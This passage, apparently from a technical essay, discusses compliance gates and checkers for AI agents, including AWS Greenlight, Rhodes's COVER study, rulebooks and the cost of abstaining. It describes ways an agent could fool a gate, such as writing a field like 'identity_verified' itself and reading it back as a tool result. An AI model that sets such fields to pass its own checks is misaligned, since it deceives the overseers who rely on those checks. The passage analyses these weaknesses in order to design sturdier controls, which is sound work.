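3. Automated reasoning, which tests statements by mathematical logic, flags rules that conflict and finds paths to resources outside the agent's approved access.
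4. The team sees which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed change would block, and decides whether to accept it.
5. The gateway or a sandbox enforces the approved policies outside the agent's own software, so the agent can't change or bypass them.

After deployment, Greenlight can propose new rules based on the agent's recent activity, and the team has to approve those too. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) quotes the analyst Frank Dickson on what this adds to the earlier service. Before the rules take effect, a solver searches every order in which an agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. It also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as reading customer files and sending email to outsiders. Soteria, by comparison, proves one plan at a time.

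*AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Matt Garman, who runs AWS, justified the product by saying that an error rate of 0.1 percent over 1,000 steps leaves a success rate of about 35 percent. The figure is closer to 37 percent ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$) if errors are independent and a single one ruins the task. A fixed gate's verdicts don't accumulate random errors in this way, but they can still be wrong because of mistakes in its rules.

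According to Dickson, AWS's documentation openly states what the proofs assume. The analysis assumes that tools report their actions accurately, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling, and some checks end without a conclusion. Dickson adds that mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is correct. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), which covers a related product that checks a model's answers, likewise notes that the quality of results depends on how well a policy is defined.

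Detecting conflicts before deployment lets the company consult a lawyer before a customer is waiting. However, Greenlight might miss the conflict over the customer's messages, depending on how the company enters the duty to erase. A gateway policy lists which calls may run, so the company would probably enter the duty as a permission to delete. Keeping the messages would comply with both that permission and the prohibition on deleting them, so the company would breach the GDPR without a warning.

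The companies that Pogorelec names are still at an early stage. One of them, LoanLogics, wants to check its agents against the thousands of policies that mortgage lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. That would be a much better test of overlapping rules than a single airline's policy.

### Deciding what code can settle

Every hybrid that divides conditions between code and a judge needs a way to sort them. "The company keeps logs for 24 months" suits code, while "the disclosure is adequate" needs a judge. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether models can make this distinction. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each sorted 832 conditions from six collections. Rhodes scored the agreement between each pair of models on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

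On clear cases, agreement between models ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. On 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates US brokers, it fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o assigned 41 of the 231 conditions to code, while Llama assigned 145. This difference is itself the problem, and it also explains part of the fall, because the score can't reach 1 when two models use a label at very different rates.

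Sending a date comparison to a judge wastes money, but sending a question of judgment to code is more dangerous, because the code returns a firm answer and nobody refers the case to a person. On the regulatory text, GPT-4o and Opus mostly made the first mistake, while Llama and Sonnet leaned towards the second. On 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent, all four leaned towards the second, sending code between 29 percent (Opus) and 71 percent (GPT-4o) of the conditions that needed judgment. A newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later sent 92 percent of them to code.

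Rhodes suggests that rules for agents look mechanical because they mention data fields. One rule forbids the agent to set `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. Code can read the field, but the agent writes it, and deciding whether the customer consented requires interpreting the conversation.

More detailed instructions with worked examples made the models agree with each other more often on regulatory text, but the answers they agreed on were not reliably right. They were right on 57.7 percent of the 71 conditions where they newly agreed, while always answering "code" would have been right on 74.6 percent.

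#### Testing the check instead of the label

Rhodes's proposed remedy, called COVER, uses the models' agreement only to nominate conditions. A model then writes a check for each nominated condition, consisting of some fields to read and a rule for combining them. Software accepts the check only if it passes four tests:

- It must do more than hand the whole question back to a model as a single field.
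- It must read fields that the agent cannot write.
- Its result must change for at least one change in those fields.
- Its result must stay the same when software rewords the record without changing the facts.

Everything else goes to the judge. The table shows the results for the credit agent's 73 conditions, of which 49 suited code.

| How conditions qualify for code | Conditions given to code | Of those, conditions that needed judgment |
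|---|---|---|
| At least three models agree | 53 | 9 |
| All four models agree | 41 | 7 |
| The written check passes the tests | 20 | 3 |

The tests cut the dangerous errors from seven to three, but they also more than halved the number of conditions that code settles. Code now handles only 17 of the 49 conditions that suit it, and the company pays for a judge on the rest. The share of correct assignments rose only from 83 to 85 percent. A check can also pass all four tests but cover only part of its condition. For example, one of the agent's obligations has three clauses, and its check covers only one of them.

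Rhodes first tried a simpler test, which accepted a check if it gave the same verdicts as a reference judge. Checks that matched the judge on one set of cases also matched it on others. But they were no more likely to concern conditions that suited code, because a judge that resembles the models misses the same problems they do.

The labels that Rhodes used as correct answers are weak. A language model assigned the labels for the regulatory text, although the study finds models unreliable at this task. For the credit agent, the labels came from the rule set's own grading field, and Rhodes counted 20 conditions marked "both" as needing judgment. If those 20 are instead counted as suited to code, only four conditions need judgment, too few to measure an error rate. The finding that models disagree is much firmer than any figure for how often they are wrong, because it doesn't depend on these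 labels. Agreement was also low, from 0.34 to 0.48, on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted independently.

Rhodes considers firms that face thousands of regulatory conditions and have nobody to sort them in advance. A company with a few dozen rules can have a lawyer and a programmer sort the conditions together before deployment. That seems safer than asking any model, and they only need to do it once for each version of the rules.

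### Facts the agent cannot write

Code that reads a fact from the wrong place can be worse than a model judge, because its verdict looks certain. Several gates accept only tool results, but that is not enough. Suppose the company's agent can update customer files. If it sets `identity_verified` to true and then reads the file back, the gate accepts the agent's own claim because it arrives as a tool result. A gate has to check who last wrote a field as well as which tool returned it.

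For the customer's record, the company could use these sources:

| Fact | Source the agent cannot write | Source to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The customer passed the identity check | Log of the login service | A field in the customer's file that the agent can edit |
| The invoice is within its retention period | Invoice date in the accounting system | The agent's summary of the invoice |
| The court order covers the message | The legal department's list of accounts and dates | Anything said in the conversation |
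| The customer confirmed the deletion | The customer's own message | The agent's report of that message |

A program can look up the first three facts if the legal department has turned the order into a list. The agent didn't write the customer's confirmation, but a model still has to interpret it and can misread it even if the source is trustworthy. Reading the message several times may not help. Rhodes had a model extract each fact five times and found that the consistency of its answers didn't distinguish conditions that needed judgment from those that suited code. For example, the model gave the same answer each time when asked whether the credit agent had given advice on restructuring a debt. This part of the study covered only 20 conditions, but it is a good reason not to treat a repeated answer as a verified fact.

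When a record lacks a field that a check needs, or the check crashes, COVER sends the condition to the judge. That is a better default than the in-car system's, which ignores a crashed check.

### Finding every rule

A hybrid also needs the right rules, and a good test score doesn't prove that it has them. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment*, loaded thirteen Canadian federal, provincial, municipal and international texts into a search index of 847 passages. But for every case, the model that scores compliance receives the same summary of the three passages closest to the question "what are the key points of this document?" The system still separated all the compliant texts from the non-compliant ones in a test of fifteen, probably because the cases were clear enough to judge from general knowledge. If a case had depended on a municipal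 by-law outside those three passages, the model would not have received it.

Searching separately for each case would be better, though similarity is a poor guide to whether a law applies. For example, a request to delete an account resembles Article 17 of the GDPR far more than it resembles a court order about output logs. ShieldAgent's method of grouping rules by action has a similar weakness when a rule about preserving data applies to a deletion.

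*Compliance Management for Federated Data Processing* (Kokash, Belloum and Grosso, 2026) starts from the circumstances instead. Its system for research on medical data uses questionnaires about jurisdiction, purpose, access roles and length of access. A language model suggests legal frameworks that may apply, and later helps to draft policies that software can enforce. This is closer to how a lawyer works, because jurisdiction and purpose often determine which law applies. A question about pending lawsuits would have led the company to the court order, but a questionnaire has gaps, like any fixed list of questions.

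Even a search that is likely to find each applicable rule can have a substantial chance of missing at least one. If it finds each rule with 95 percent probability, independently of the others, it finds all four sets of rules in the customer's case only $0.95^4 \approx 81$ percent of the time.

No later step can repair an omission. Let $R$ be the rules in the checker, and suppose the search missed one prohibition $f^*$, the court order. For a proposed deletion $c$, the correct verdict is

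$$\text{allow}_{R \cup \{f^*\}}(c) \iff \text{allow}_R(c) \land \neg f^*(c)$$

The checker proves $\text{allow}_R(c)$ from true facts and correctly translated rules. But the order covers the message, so $f^*(c)$ is true and the deletion is unlawful. The proof contains no mistake, so checking it again, running a second solver or verifying the solver's code would all confirm it. However, it covers only some of the rules that bind the company. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Greenlight looks for gaps as well as conflicts. Still, a solver can't derive that a court order exists if nobody gave it the order.

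Blocking by default helps only if permissions are narrow. An omitted permission soon becomes obvious because the agent can't do its work, but an omitted prohibition goes unnoticed when a broad permission, such as "the agent may erase messages on a valid request", already covers the call. The company can narrow that permission by requiring that a fresh search of the legal department's list of preservation orders find no match for the customer. New orders then take effect as soon as a lawyer adds them to the list, without anyone rewriting the gate's rules.

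## Acting when rules cannot all be met or the answer is uncertain

Even a checker with all the right rules will receive some calls that it can neither clear as lawful nor simply reject. This happens for three reasons, and each needs a different response.

| Situation | Example from the customer's record | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Every option violates a rule | The US court order covers a message, the customer has a right to its erasure, and no exemption applies | A change in one of the duties, such as a narrower court order |
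| The law is unsettled | Lawyers disagree about whether the GDPR's exemption for legal claims covers the message | A legal opinion, a regulator's advice or a court decision |
| The checker lacks a fact | Nobody has recorded whether the court order covers this customer's account | A look at the legal department's files |

If a gate returns the same "deny" in all three situations, staff may debate the law when they only need to look something up.

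A fact can also create a conflict between rules that are normally compatible. In an example from Robaldo and Pozzato, one rule requires drivers to pay £3 at the parking meter and another prohibits cash payments. Drivers can obey both until they park at a meter that accepts only cash. Robaldo and Pozzato argue that nobody should face a sanction for failing to do the impossible. That seems fair, but a company can't rely on it when its duties come from two countries, because a US court may not accept an EU duty as an excuse.

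### Why refusing is not always safe

Suppose the customer's erasure request arrives on 2 March, so the GDPR requires an answer by 2 April. The agent proposes `delete_record` on 3 March, and the gate blocks the call because it would destroy invoices. The agent tries again on 10 and 20 March, and the gate blocks both calls. Each block is correct, but on 3 April the company is in breach because nobody has erased the profile, which no rule required it to keep, or written to the customer about the rest of the record.

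A gate that only blocks calls won't send the notices required when a company delays or refuses erasure. Under the GDPR, the company can take up to two more months if the complexity or number of requests makes this necessary, but it must tell the customer why within the first month. If it decides not to erase something, it must explain that within the first month too and mention the customer's right to complain to a regulator.

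The software should therefore start tracking the deadline when the request arrives. If a lawyer needs up to ten days to review a case, the file has to reach the lawyer by 23 March. Blocking an irreversible call is usually still the right first step, because it gives people time to decide.

### Rulebooks for choosing among violations

A self-driving car can't refuse to act, because if it is heading for an obstacle, something will happen whatever its software decides. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method used by the company nuTonomy that has no concept of an infeasible situation, so the car always picks the least bad outcome.

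Each rule in a rulebook is a function $r$ that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 meaning full compliance. For a speed limit, $r$ could be the number of seconds the car spends above the limit. This is more useful than a yes-or-no test, because a car that has to break the limit will then do so as briefly as possible. A priority relation says which rules matter more, but it doesn't have to rank every pair. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if

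$$\forall r:\ r(x) > r(y) \ \Rightarrow\ \exists r' \succ r:\ r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In words, wherever $x$ does worse than $y$, it must do better on some more important rule.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has an obstacle in its lane and four possible paths. A 1 means the path violates the rule.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close | Length |
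|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Avoiding a blockage is the most important rule and keeping the path short is the least important. Nobody has ranked lane keeping against clearance. Paths b, c and d all beat a because they are longer but not blocked, and c beats d because it is shorter and otherwise equal. But b and c remain unranked, because b violates clearance and c violates lane keeping. The car takes c if the designers rank clearance above lane keeping, and b if they choose the opposite order.

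*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out that strict rankings and weighted sums are both special cases of a rulebook. A weighted sum, like the penalties in weak constraints, scores both b and c, so one will usually rank above the other even if nobody has considered which rule matters more.

The company could apply a rulebook to a message that it must both erase and preserve. Suppose it can delete the message, leave it in the support database, or move it to a locked archive that only lawyers can open. Deleting the message violates the US order. The other two options violate the EU duty, but the archive arguably does so less seriously because fewer people can use the data. The archive therefore ranks above the support database, but neither the archive nor deletion ranks above the other. The checker can rule out the database without anyone ranking EU law against US law,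 and a person then chooses between the archive and deletion. Until that person decides, archiving the message is safer because the company can still delete it later. A court might consider any continued storage the same breach, but the GDPR requires regulators to consider an infringement's gravity, and any steps taken to limit the damage, when they set a fine.

Rulebooks take work to maintain. Adding a rule can reverse earlier comparisons unless the new rule ranks below all the others, and a new court order rarely would. In 2019 nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. The right order of the rules can also depend on the circumstances. In *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, making progress may rank above staying on the correct side of the road for an ambulance on duty.

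The original rulebooks compare outcomes that are already known, but a planner has to choose before it knows what will happen. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a car approaching pedestrians at 15 metres per second. If it keeps its speed, there is a 0.1 percent chance that it hits someone. If it slows gently, some pedestrians may think that it is letting them cross, which raises the chance to 1 percent, though at a lower speed. With the squared collision speed as the measure of violation, the two options compare like this:

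| | Average violation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.225 | 225 |
| Slow gently | 1.75 | 175 |

Keeping speed is better on average, but slowing is better in the worst case. The car could also brake hard or swerve, which would avoid a collision but violate less important rules. Any of the four options can be best, depending on how the designers measure risk and how much they accept. A company has to make a similar choice when the law is unsettled. If its lawyers see a 5 percent chance that a deletion is unlawful, someone has to decide whether to accept that risk.

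### Normative supervisors for learning agents

Researchers have also studied this choice in agents that learn by trial and error. In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a supervisor for a program that had learned to play Pac-Man. They forbade it to eat ghosts, although eating one earns 200 points. Before every move, the supervisor translated the state of the game and the rules into defeasible deontic logic and removed the moves that broke a rule. The program then chose the best remaining move. If every move broke a rule, the supervisor picked the one with the highest score:

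$$\text{score} = \text{norms complied with} - \text{norms violated}$$

As in input/output logic, the result depends on how the encoder divides the rules. Suppose the encoder writes the EU duty to erase as one norm and the US order as two, one for messages and one for attachments. Deleting a message with an attachment then scores $1 - 2 = -1$ and keeping it scores $2 - 1 = 1$, so the company keeps it. If the encoder had split the EU duty into three norms, the company would have deleted the message.

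Later work moved the rules into training. In 2022, Neufeld used the supervisor to punish violations while the agent was learning, instead of filtering its moves afterwards. Another method, normative restraining bolts, attached a penalty to each type of violation, but people had to find the right penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever a norm changed. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) treats each norm as a separate objective with its own priority. Its algorithm calculates penalties that enforce these priorities, and users can switch a norm off after training. People still have to decide which norm takes priority when obeying one means violating another.

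*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) looks for the most important set of norms that don't conflict, under a policy that the user can adjust. It builds on earlier work in which an agent permanently drops the norms that lose a conflict. Permanently dropping the duty to erase the messages would be a mistake for the company, because it can erase them once the US order ends, but the checker would no longer flag that duty.

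### Who may set the order

In one of nuTonomy's experiments, the order of the rules determined which vehicle the simulated car hit. Two vehicles appeared about 12 metres in front of the car, too close for it to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because this gave it more room to brake. When the rulebook ranked avoiding collisions that were the car's fault above avoiding those that others caused, the car stayed in its lane and hit a vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed but without being at fault. A manufacturer has an obvious interest in that order, which its passengers may not share. Censi and colleagues conclude that national and global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities on safety and liability after public discussion.

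A company can rank its own policies, but for the laws of a single country it has to follow the order of precedence set by legislatures and courts. If EU and US law conflict and the company ranks one above the other, it is deciding which law to break. Someone who can take responsibility for that decision, such as the company's general counsel, should make it, and the record should describe the resulting action as a breach.

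Expected penalties, meaning the chance of getting caught times the size of the fine, are a poor basis for the order because they make an unlawful option look better the more easily the company could hide it. Economists defend something similar for contracts, where a party may break a promise and pay damages if that leaves nobody worse off. But their argument assumes that the other side gets compensated, and a fine for destroying evidence doesn't bring the evidence back.

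Tax penalties show what can go wrong when a system chooses its answers to minimise cost. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) estimates the cost of an AI tax preparer's mistakes from US penalties. If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the excess. If it understates the tax by more than \$5,000 or 10 percent of the amount due, whichever is larger, the cost is 20 percent of the shortfall. Smaller understatements cost nothing. This is a reasonable way to price honest mistakes, but a system minimising this cost would have no reason to report the last \$5,000 of anyone's tax, even though it easily could.

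Ranking laws by expected penalty is therefore not compliance. When every option is unlawful, though, the penalties are some evidence of how important each rule is in its legal system, and a company can reasonably weigh them alongside the harm to the people affected.

### When abstaining pays

Jurayj and colleagues also provide good evidence on when a system should decline to answer. They tested GPT-5 on the 100 tax calculations in SARA, where an answer had to be correct to the nearest dollar. GPT-5 either answered directly or wrote a Prolog program, and some of the programs could use a version of the statute that experts had already encoded. The system abstained if a program failed to run or two solutions disagreed. In the last column, I calculated when each method is the cheapest of the four, assuming that an abstention costs \$270 and every error costs the same amount.

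| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Cheapest if an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | Under \$90 |
| One program with the expert-written statute | 86 | 9 | 5 | \$90 to \$450 |
| Two such programs that agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | \$450 to \$2,565 |
| One such program that agrees with one written without the expert's version | 50 | 2 | 48 | Over \$2,565 |

The range for each method comes from comparing total costs. Let $E$ be the cost of an error and $A$ the cost of an abstention. The most cautious method beats direct answering when

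$$24E > 2E + 48A \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad E > \tfrac{48}{22}A \approx 2.2A$$

With $A = \$270$, the average Americans spend on filing their taxes, this means an error that costs more than about \$589. But the two methods in between are cheaper until an error costs 9.5 times as much as an abstention. The expert-written statute accounts for most of the improvement over direct answers, and the strictest agreement test mainly adds abstentions. GPT-5's direct score may be too high, since models may have seen SARA in training.

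Under the paper's penalties, the most cautious method costs an average of \$129.60 per case, all of it from its 48 abstentions. Its two errors cost nothing because both were small understatements. A single program with the expert-written statute costs only \$15.78. The paper's discussion attributes this figure to a system that compares two solutions, but its results list it under the single program. These figures would change if the formula penalized small understatements.

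More generally, if an answer has probability $p$ of being wrong, an error costs $E$ and abstaining costs $A$, a system should answer only when $pE < A$. If a lawyer's review costs €50 and a wrongful deletion costs €50,000, the gate should decide alone only when its chance of being wrong is below 0.1 percent. This calculation is a sound way to decide when to ask a person, but not whether to break a law that the company could obey. The cost of abstaining also rises as a deadline approaches, because waiting can itself become a breach.

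### Missing and contradictory facts

A system can abstain only if it notices the problem. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested six models on defective SARA cases, with instructions to return no answer if the facts didn't determine the tax. In 78 cases a necessary number was missing, and the models abstained on 27 to 92 percent of them. In another 108 cases, two statements contradicted each other, such as that Alice and Bob file jointly and that they file separately. The four models that were most accurate on intact cases abstained on at most 15 percent of the contradictory ones. They usually gave the same answer as for the intact case, without indicating a problem.

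The same four models flagged 75 to 83 percent of the contradictions when prompted separately just to check the facts. Abstaining whenever this check reported a contradiction lowered accuracy on intact cases by at most 5.1 percentage points. Repeating the calculation worked less well, since three attempts disagreed on only 11 to 35 percent of the contradictory cases.

The check was much less useful for missing facts. It reported something missing in 80 percent of the intact cases, often a detail that a strict reader could ask for, such as the taxpayer's age. Escalating every such report would overwhelm a company's reviewers, so it would be better to list the facts each rule needs and have code test whether they are present. The contradictions concerned facts about one taxpayer under one country's law, so the results don't show whether models would notice a conflict between two laws.

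### Handing the case to a person

A reviewer shouldn't have to reconstruct the case from a log. The checker should hand over:

- the exact call and any effects that nobody could undo
- the reason it can't decide: a conflict, an unsettled question or a missing fact
- the wording and version of each relevant rule, and the source of each fact
- the other available options and the rules that each would violate
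- the deadline, and what the system will do if nobody replies

The experiments on gates described so far did not measure how accurately people decide such cases. Jurayj and colleagues' cost formula assumes that the human expert never makes a mistake. If reviewers are wrong in a share $h$ of cases, each abstention costs $A + hE$, and the most cautious method beats direct answering only when

$$(22 - 48h)\,E > 48A$$

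With $h$ at 10 percent, the break-even cost of an error rises from \$589 to about \$753. If $h$ is above 46 percent, abstaining never saves money. In the experiment that Posner and Saran repeated, the 61 federal judges departed from the designated answer 48 percent of the time. Some of those answers were debatable, and choice of law isn't tax law, but the result is still a good reason to measure reviewers' accuracy. A company can do this by mixing cases with known answers into their work.

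Abstaining also adds to reviewers' workload. If a company gets 1,000 requests a month and each review takes 15 minutes, reviewers spend 120 hours a month when the system abstains on 48 percent of requests and 25 hours when it abstains on 10 percent. Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless cases may also start approving requests without reading them closely.

A person can do more than approve or reject the call, because some legal routes can change the duties themselves:

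- A lawyer can ask the US court to narrow or clarify its order. OpenAI's duty to preserve European conversations ended after this kind of negotiation.
- A company caught between US sanctions and the EU's Blocking Statute can apply to the European Commission for an authorisation.
- Many tax authorities give advance rulings on how they will treat a transaction.
- The GDPR provides for consulting the regulator before certain high-risk processing. The regulator has up to eight weeks to give advice and can take six more, so this suits a general retention practice better than one customer's request.
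- The other party can waive a contractual duty, and a customer who learns about the lawsuit may agree to a narrower erasure request.

An agent can draft these applications, but someone with authority to represent the company has to make them. The gate should then store the decision with its scope and end date. If a lawyer decides to keep one customer's messages until a lawsuit ends, that decision doesn't cover other customers, and it shouldn't outlast the lawsuit.
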